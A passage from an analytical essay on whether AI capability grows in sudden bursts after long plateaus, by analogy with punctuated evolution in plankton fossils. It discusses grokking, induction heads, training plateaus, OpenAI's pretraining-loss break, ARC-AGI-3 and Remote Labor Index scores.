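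This probably strengthens the evidence for an acceleration. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, the best horizon grew from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to about 30 minutes in October 2024, all within the easy region. The faster growth after that came in the hard region, so the contrast between the two periods would be larger if growth were measured by difficulty.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could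 change the doubling time as well.

Later results suggest that progress has not slowed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating Epoch AI's index with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts above the earlier trend for reasoning models. If the faster growth that began in 2024 has continued or sped up further, it isn't yet a burst like that of *G. tumida*, because *G. tumida* settled down afterwards.

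### Many developers, one curve

Neither acceleration was measured within a single line of models. Of the 17 records in Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI set ten, Google and DeepMind five, Anthropic one, and Microsoft and NVIDIA one together. METR's trend also combines models from different developers.

Pooling several model families can create a break that occurred in none of them. Suppose one developer's models score 100 at the start and gain 8 points a year, while a rival's score 92 and gain 16. The rival takes the lead after one year, and the record then rises twice as fast, though neither developer's rate of progress changed. Pooling can also hide jumps. If several developers each make no progress for two years and then improve sharply, but at different times, the record will rise in small, fairly even steps. A palaeontologist who measured only the largest shell in each layer, whatever its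 species, would have both problems.

Tracking a single developer's models avoids confusing differences between developers with changes over time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one company and draws on information that outsiders lack. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers cannot check the explanation. The 1.9-fold figure is a ratio of two rates of improvement, so Anthropic's models were already getting better before October 2025.

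## Sudden learning within a single training run

A single training run is the strictest kind of unbranched AI lineage. The network starts with random weights, and a learning rule changes them slightly at each step, so each version comes directly from the one before. The lineage splits only if someone copies a checkpoint and trains the copy separately. A sudden gain in capability within one run therefore cannot result from one network replacing another.

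In many experiments, a network makes almost no visible progress on a task for thousands of training steps and then masters it quickly, even though the data and the learning rule stay the same.

### How a smooth rule produces a plateau

The clearest explanation comes from a network simple enough that its learning can be solved exactly. The network only multiplies its input by one layer of weights and the result by a second layer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how such a network learns the features of its data. A feature is an association between an input pattern and an output pattern, with strength *s*.

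The network represents a feature as the product of two quantities, *a* in the first layer and *b* in the second. Training changes each one at a rate proportional to the other. If both start out tiny, neither can grow quickly, because each is waiting for the other. When the two are equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows

τ *du*/*dt* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where τ sets the unit of time. The factor *u* keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor (*s* − *u*) slows it again as the feature nears full strength. The time needed to get from a starting value *u*₀ to a later value *u* is

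*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*u*(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*))]

For a feature with *s* = 1, this gives:

| Starting value | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 90% | Length of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4τ | 4.6τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 8.0τ | 2.2τ |

A network that starts from a value a thousand times smaller stays on the plateau more than twice as long, but its rise takes exactly the same amount of time. Its rise therefore looks more abrupt on a graph of the whole run, although both networks follow the same equation.

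The feature grows throughout the plateau. While *u* is small, it doubles about every 0.35τ, so it takes about ten doublings to get from 0.000001 to 0.001, during which the network's error on that feature falls by only 0.2%. A plot of the error would therefore look flat, while a plot of the logarithm of *u* would rise in a straight line.

The network also learns stronger features first. Starting from a strength of 0.001, a feature with *s* = 1 reaches half its final strength after 3.5τ, while one with *s* = 0.5 takes 6.2τ. A network with several features to learn can therefore improve in a series of steps. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the network "appears frozen" for a time that grows with the logarithm of one over the starting size, then moves to the next level in a roughly fixed time.

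Real networks are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in a nonlinear network on one task, but warned that the match probably depended on the problem. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that exact analyses of how long the plateau lasts still mostly cover linear networks and others with similarly simple structure. The equation proves that smooth learning can produce a jump, but not that it produces the jumps in language models.

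### Grokking

The best-known jump within a training run appears in *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a small transformer (about 400,000 parameters), the type of network behind modern language models. Its task was division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. They trained it on half of all the possible equations, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half.

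The network got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, evidently by memorising them. On the unseen equations it barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers used the name "grokking" for this late generalisation, which comes long after a network has memorised its training data.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In a related task, when the network trained on roughly 25% to 30% of the equations, removing 1% of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With plentiful data, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together.

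A lot changed inside the network during the flat stretch. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs, and worked out how the finished network did it. The network treated numbers as rotations around a circle. To add 100 and 20, for example, you turn 100 steps and then 20 more around a circle of 113 steps, and land on 7. The network used five such circles, each with its own frequency, and combined their results.

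Knowing the method, the researchers could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for it. One measure kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and recorded how well the network did with those alone. Another removed those frequencies and recorded how much worse it did on the training examples, which showed how far it had stopped relying on memory. The run fell into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
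|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | It stores the training answers | Low |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method gradually takes over from memory | Still low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The stored answers disappear | Rises sharply |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The network had therefore largely built the general method before its test scores improved. The scores rose when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

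For most of the plateau, one set of weights thus contained two solutions, and one eventually displaced the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that a theory of competition between the two correctly predicted further effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution when training continues on too little data. The process resembles one plankton variant replacing another, but within a single individual. It isn't branching, because the two solutions shared the same weights and were never separate networks.

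Hidden progress is much easier to find after training than during it. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to look for, and they had no way to predict when the scores would rise. According to the 2026 review, researchers usually derive measures of hidden progress from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

### Induction heads

Language models also go through an abrupt change early in pretraining. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training to study induction heads. These are attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Captain Orlova" once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Orlova" the next time "Captain"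 appears.

The researchers measured how much each model benefited from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, the gap was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 50% more probability, on a geometric average, at the 500th token than at the 50th. The induction heads also formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

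Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the jump. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form these heads and never made the jump, but it did once the researchers changed its design so that one layer could form them. When they disabled the heads in small attention-only models, nearly all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads formed at the same time as the jump, and with about 15 checkpoints per model, such a coincidence is not very surprising.

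Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later derived how long a simplified transformer must train before an induction head forms. The training time grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Only three of the directions in which the weights could move accounted for the head's appearance. As in the linear network, a few quantities growing together were enough to produce the jump.

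### Attention as the bottleneck

Since 2025, researchers have studied sudden learning outside grokking's unusual conditions, in which a network sees the same few examples thousands of times. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, gave a one-layer transformer new examples at every step, so memorising them would not help. The model had to copy the first of 16 numbers and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For 5, 14 and 9, the answers would be 5, 2 and 6.

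The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network learned the easy part, copying the first number, and otherwise tended to repeat itself. But the share of its attention on the correct positions was already rising, even between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and weakening it lengthened the plateau. Supplying the finished version of the network's other main component made little difference, so the slow part was learning which positions to attend to.

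The same bottleneck appears in language models trained on ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues, whose repeated Pythia runs showed that chance affects which small models learn a skill, also examined when each model learned it. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the rise took no more than about 0.7% of the run. The timing varied between random seeds, but larger models learned earlier on average.

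The researchers then inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier network could evidently already use the right information once the heads attended to it. That is good evidence that some of the necessary learning came before the jump, but the test covers only the last checkpoint of the plateau and doesn't show how long that learning took.

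*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer parallel to grokking. The researchers tested small language models on pairs of sentences that differed in one point of grammar, and separated the pairs whose key phrase had appeared in the training text from those whose key phrase had not. For all five kinds of grammar tested, the models generalised to the unfamiliar phrases only after a delay.

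### Jumps in reinforcement learning

Post-training can produce jumps too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tried this on Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The problems came from a puzzle game about sorting robots, rewritten in an invented programming language that the model could not have seen. The model solved none of the chosen puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

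Rewarding only fully correct programs from the start taught the model nothing, because the method learns from differences in reward between attempts and every attempt failed. So the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then switched back to the strict reward, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before rising suddenly. The finished model solved essentially all the test puzzles. The researchers saw similar jumps with other models and other kinds of problem.

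A rough calculation suggests that the wait was so long because early successes were rare. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model writes about one correct program every 13 steps, but at 1% it writes about eight per step. Each success gives the model more to learn from, so the success rate grows faster as it rises, much as in the plateau equation.

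All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden on a graph, but here the score is also the training signal, so a different scoring rule would have changed the model as well as the graph. The mixture of problems also affects how the model learns. According to the theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a long plateau followed by a rapid rise occurs when the next problems are much harder than those the model can already solve. Until it can solve the harder ones reliably, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which teach it very little. Developers may therefore be able to remove some jumps by adding problems of intermediate difficulty.

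### Why the total loss stays smooth

A model's overall loss mostly falls smoothly during training, apart from the bump when induction heads form. Individual skills could still arrive suddenly if there are many of them and they arrive at different times, because the separate steps in loss would add up to a roughly smooth curve.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, made this precise. They assumed that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, which they called quanta, each either learned or not. The pieces differ in how often they help to predict text: the *k*th most useful one helps with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If the model learns them in order of usefulness, then after *n* pieces its loss is approximately

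*L* = *a* + *C n*^−α

where *a* is the loss that would remain if it had learned everything, and *C* is a constant. This is a smooth curve, even though every piece arrived in a single step.

If α = 1, about 6% of the removable loss is left after ten pieces, about 0.6% after 100, and about 0.06% after 1,000. The 101st piece may turn complete failure into complete success on the problems that need it, but it lowers the total loss by only 0.006% of the original removable loss, which is too little to notice on a graph of the total.

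They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. For each subtask, the network had to say whether three particular digits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Language models fit the theory less neatly. For some tokens in ordinary text, the loss dropped at one model size, as it should if a single piece were responsible, but for most it fell over several sizes. That could mean that several pieces contribute to each prediction, or that learning is gradual and there are no separate pieces. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise.

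Other researchers have since modified the model. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar spread of subtasks from the structure of the data, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. The general point still holds, because it requires only that networks learn many skills at different times, even if each skill takes a while to learn.

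*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) provides more direct evidence from inside a run. The researchers divided the loss by individual example and by the direction in which the weights were moving, then grouped examples whose loss changed at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping whole loss curves separated the positions of the digits, but only the finer division also revealed when the model learned to carry. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment of greatest acceleration. Every curve has such a moment, so the date alone doesn't establish that the change was sharp.

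A smooth loss curve is poor evidence of whether individual abilities are improving steadily or in jumps, since either pattern could produce it.

### Do small experiments apply to frontier models?

Most of this evidence comes from networks thousands of times smaller than the leading models. The tasks also tend to have a single correct method that a network either finds or doesn't, which makes sudden jumps more likely. Writing a good legal brief, by contrast, requires many abilities, so there may be no single moment when a model learns to do it.

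Grokking depends on the set-up. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, so it isn't confined to arithmetic. But they had to induce it there, and they could also eliminate it from the arithmetic tasks where it normally occurs. We therefore shouldn't expect a large model to acquire every ability this way.

The newer work on pretraining partly answers the objection because Pythia is a real family of language models trained on ordinary text. Symptoms of the plateau also appear in larger models. During the plateau, Gopalani and Hu's small transformer represented different positions in its output almost identically, with a similarity of about 0.95 out of 1. In OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. This shows that a large model goes through a similar early stage,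 but not that its later abilities appear suddenly.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models with up to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. They learned copying first and multistep arithmetic much later, and they mostly learned combined tasks after their components. These results give some support to the idea that models learn distinct skills outside toy problems too.

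It is weak evidence of suddenness, though, because an ability that improves at a constant rate also crosses a fixed threshold at a particular point in training. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, and the whole induction-head transition would fit into an eighth of that gap. Settling the question would take much more frequent checkpoints from a frontier model, and developers seldom release those. For now, it is reasonable to think that frontier models learn some narrow skills abruptly during training, but nobody has shown that broad capability arrives that way.

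### Is it punctuated gradualism?

These cases fit the unbranched part of the pattern better than any fossil does, because training computes each set of weights from the one before. Paleontologists have to infer continuity from a series of similar shapes.

The tempo fits less well than the usual graphs suggest. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, which stretches the early steps and squeezes the later ones together. On an ordinary axis, the flat stretch before the jump is often not much longer than the jump:

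| Case | Flat stretch | Rise | Rise as a share of the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G. tumida* | 4.8 million years | 0.6 million years | 13% |
| Plateau equation, starting at 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 2.2τ | 38% |
| Grokking, addition modulo 113 | 9,400 epochs | 4,600 epochs | 49% |
| Induction heads | 2.5 billion tokens | 2.5 billion tokens | 100% |
| Grokking, division modulo 97 | About 100,000 steps | Up to 900,000 steps | Up to 900% |

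The plateau equation would match the plankton only if *u* started at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Induction heads appear only 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training, so nearly all the stability comes afterwards. The skills that Baherwani and colleagues tracked in Pythia are better examples of a burst, and the robot puzzles may be too.

Whether the flat stretch counts as stasis depends on what one measures. The test scores of the network that learned to add modulo 113 stayed flat for thousands of epochs, but its internal structure was changing the whole time, and checkpoints from the two ends of the plateau would be easy to tell apart. Palaeontologists have the same problem with *Fohsella*, whose shells preserve evidence of a change of habitat that their outline does not show. They can usually measure only what fossilised, whereas an AI developer who has kept the checkpoints can examine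 every weight.

The plateau equation also implies that changes during a training plateau add up, so each step brings the model closer to the end of the plateau. Stasis in a species can have a different cause. If a species stays the same because its environment swings back and forth, its changes cancel out, and a million years of stasis brings it no closer to a new form.

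## Jumps between successive versions of a model family

Within a training run, each set of weights comes from the one before. But a new release may not come from the previous release's weights, because a developer can change the data, network size and training method all at once. A series of releases matches punctuated gradualism only if the developer kept to a single line of models throughout and capability stayed about the same over several releases, then rose much faster for a limited time.

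### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The best series from a single developer is OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict text. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each token in a text. In Raschka's example, a model gives "chocolate" a 20% probability of following "I really like", so the value for that token is about 1.6. OpenAI used the same sample of its own code, held out from training, for models from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, plus one unreleased internal model.

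Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' losses and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The geometric mean of the probability that a model assigns to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one. Going by the fitted lines, the loss fell more in the nine months after the break (about 0.12) than in the three or four years before it (0.07 to 0.09).

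Cotra, Denain and Cunningham point out that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by less than the previous one. If the first increase takes the removable part of the loss from 1 to 0.8, the second takes it to 0.64, a drop of 0.16 rather than 0.2. A developer whose computation grows at a steady rate should therefore see the loss fall more and more slowly.

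The long flat stretch looks like stasis. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. That fits the definition of stasis that Lieberman and Strotz defend for fossils, which compares only the two ends of a series. Part of the 0.022 a year may come from the step between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before the flat stretch began.

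GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, complicates this because its loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 more than a year later. In between, OpenAI went back to models with a higher loss, so the first part of the 2026 improvement only regained a level it had already reached with a bigger network. The lowest loss reached by OpenAI's base models dropped in early 2025, stayed flat for a year, and then fell steeply.

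Some of the flatness may also be trivial, because releases that share a base model have the same pretraining loss by definition, however much their post-training differs. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss. If OpenAI built several releases on one base, their data points are repeated measurements of a single network, so they aren't evidence of stasis.

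A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also have flattened the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected its figures for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a 100-token text is 50 nats, or 0.5 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 90 tokens, an equally good model scores 0.56 per token. That increase would cancel more than two years of improvement at the earlier rate. The switch came long before 2026, so it can't explain the break, but it could exaggerate the contrast.

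The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small. A small sample matters less here than in a survey, because every model predicts the same text, so much of the sampling error cancels out in comparisons between them. The choice of text is a bigger problem, because a developer that puts more code into its training data will get better at predicting code in particular. The same models might show a milder break on ordinary prose.

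There are also only about a dozen models, so a broken line has to fit much better than a straight one to get a better corrected Akaike score. A sevenfold change of slope probably improves the fit enough, though GPT-4.5 shows how far a single model can lie from the line.

The steep fall in loss hadn't ended by November 2026, since the internal model's loss was even lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Unlike *G. tumida*, OpenAI's series has had no second flat stretch so far, so the steep fall may be the start of a burst or a lasting change of pace.

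The series is one lineage in the loose sense. OpenAI developed reasoning models alongside its general ones for part of the flat stretch, but the two diverged mainly in post-training, which would not affect the base models' loss. In the strict sense, the lineage broke at least once, because OpenAI's president described GPT-5.5 as a new pretraining run.

### What the loss leaves out

OpenAI's models were improving all through the flat stretch by other measures. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, according to Lorica, who attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI gives o3 a slightly lower score, 147, and its later figures for OpenAI rise fairly evenly:

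| Model | Date | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

The index rose by eight points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro, while the loss barely changed. Some of the rise may reflect which products were chosen, because the table mixes standard models with "Pro" versions and a coding version. Even so, a rise this large makes it hard to say the whole lineage was in stasis.

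How much this matters depends on whether loss or the index is the more fundamental measure. Pachocki argues that pretraining produces a model's intelligence and that the other methods mostly harness it. On that view, the flat loss was the important fact about 2023 to 2025, and the gains on the index came from making better use of what the base models already knew. But the index rose about 20 points with no change in loss, a gain that would have taken well over two years at the rate of progress before 2024.

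*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's case against a proposal by Pachocki that companies use loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection also applies to the historical record that OpenAI compiled, but the other two have little force against it because no limit existed at the time.

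Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which falls over time like OpenAI's. Comparing the heights of the two curves is of little use because tokenizers and training data differ between companies, but comparing their shapes is more informative. A break in both curves in the same month would point to a shared cause, while a break in OpenAI's alone would point to something in that company's history.

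*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers some evidence on whether the recent fall in loss carried over into practical work. It uses OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied. By September the extrapolated figure was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes. Naam is comparing the data with very steep forecasts, so growth well below them could still be fast. But the gap is a reason not to assume that a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss means a sevenfold change in the pace of everything else.

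### ARC-AGI-3

Benchmark scores can make much larger jumps. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Human testers could solve every game. The leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and eight months later an OpenAI model scored 100%.

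| Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models at launch | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Constantin (2026) stresses in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapted set-up's software accounts for the whole gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also depended on it.

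The amount of reasoning also mattered, but only in the standard set-up, where GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. In the adapted set-up it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium to maximum. Apparently, the model could solve nearly all the games but lost much of that ability when the software discarded its reasoning. The scores of under 1% in March and 100% in November therefore come from two different measurements.

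The standard column still contains a jump of at least 61 points in a little over five months. The jump fails the stasis test, though, because there is no long series of scores from before March. The benchmark was new, and scores near zero may only mean that every model was still below the lowest level of ability it could measure.

The two intervals can be roughly compared by converting the scores into ability, θ, with the curve from the earlier discussion of floors and ceilings. A score under 1% puts θ below −4.6, 62.7% puts it at 0.5, and 70.3% puts it at 0.9. On this scale, ability rose by about one unit a month until September and by about 0.14 a month afterwards. The slowdown is consistent with the end of a burst, but three points can't establish one, and GPT-6.2 was a minor update, so perhaps we shouldn't expect it to match a new generation.

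Other lines improved on the test in the same year. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard set-up. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source programs that run offline, with 72.56%. When unrelated lineages all jump on one test within months, the most likely explanation is something they share, rather than something specific to OpenAI's line. They may have passed the same threshold of difficulty, or developers may have started to work on this kind of task once a prominent test for it existed.

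### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI assembled 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

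In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. If these were successive versions of one model, its success rate roughly doubled in about two months.

They are not obviously successive versions. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1, and Anthropic sells it beside Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz finds it no better than Opus for most purposes and recommends it for the hardest, longest tasks. An earlier round of testing also included both names. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results from July, which can be set against Anthropic's figures from November:

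| | Opus | Fable | Fable relative to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 8.3% (Opus 4.8) | 16.1% (Fable 5) | 1.9 times |
| November 2026 | About 21% (Opus 5.5) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | 2.0 times |
| Growth | 2.5 times | 2.6 times | |

Fable was about twice as successful as Opus both times. The doubling from 21% to 41.3% therefore reflects a gap between them that already existed in July, and it looks like a jump only if one follows Opus up to September and then switches to Fable. Under each name, the success rate grew about two and a half times in four months, which is fast. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) grew somewhat more for Fable than for Opus, 3.7-fold against 2.9-fold.

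The July ratio is not entirely fair to Opus. The testers set a spending limit of $150 per project for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more, and $50 for the other models. They also tested Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 projects, because US export controls interrupted the work. If it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

Scores were already rising before Opus 4.8. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, and Opus 4.6 later raised the record to 4.17%. For the July round, the testers added a second agent that plays a demanding client, inspects the work and sends it back for correction. Some of the rise from 4.17% with Opus 4.6 to 8.3% with Opus 4.8 must come from this change, but the scores alone can't show how much.

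Going from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 is not rapid change within an unbranched line, whether or not the two models share a recipe. Fable's higher price suggests a larger network. If it is the larger version of the same recipe, Opus and Fable belong to one loose lineage, and a fair series should follow one size. If Anthropic develops them by diverging recipes, the lineage has branched, since both are still receiving new versions.

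The same difficulty affects METR's graph of Anthropic's scores on a capability index, the basis of the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph in several ways, including with only the Opus models and with Anthropic's largest model at each date (first Opus, then Mythos). dprkay suspects a substantial jump when Mythos arrived, followed by moderately faster progress. A jump alone doesn't fit the scores, as METR had already shown, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits them quite well. Part of the measured acceleration may therefore come from a switch to a bigger model. This is only a plausible alternative, because dprkay had to guess which of the unnamed models in METR's graph were Mythos models.

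Other tests of real work give less impressive results than 41.3%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The two results are compatible, because a client may accept freelance work that an employer would send back. Since all six models fell short, this standard can't show whether capability jumped between versions.

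### A steady series for comparison

Unlike these cases, results on TasteVal show no visible break. The test, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures a model's judgment in choosing experiments. The model designs experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research and draws the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent runs them, so improvements in coding don't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

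Three doublings in nine months make an eightfold gain, but the growth rate was constant, so there was no burst. At that rate, the models would have matched the experts about three and a half months before they reached 2.3 times the experts' efficiency. A pass/fail test of whether a model could beat the best expert would have switched from fail to pass around the middle of 2026, perhaps between two neighbouring releases, even though the growth rate had not changed.

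TasteVal covers less than a year, so it can't show whether the doubling was slower before December 2025. It does overlap with the break in OpenAI's loss, and the doubling continued through that month at about the same pace.

### What could cause a burst within one line

The simplest potential explanation for a jump is more computing power. A graph of loss against training computation would test this, and Raschka would like to see one, but OpenAI's chart gives only dates.

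The effects of new data and new methods are harder to isolate, because developers tend to change them together. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated them by taking one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, training small models on combinations of the two, and comparing the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, and a simple sum of them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

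Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Other improvements bring large gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. In such cases, the gain can't be divided into fixed shares from computation and method. Suppose a small run with the old method has a loss of 1.00. More computation alone would lower it to 0.94, a new method alone to 0.97, and both together to 0.86. The separate reductions add up to 0.09, but the total reduction is 0.14, so the remaining 0.05 comes from combining the two.

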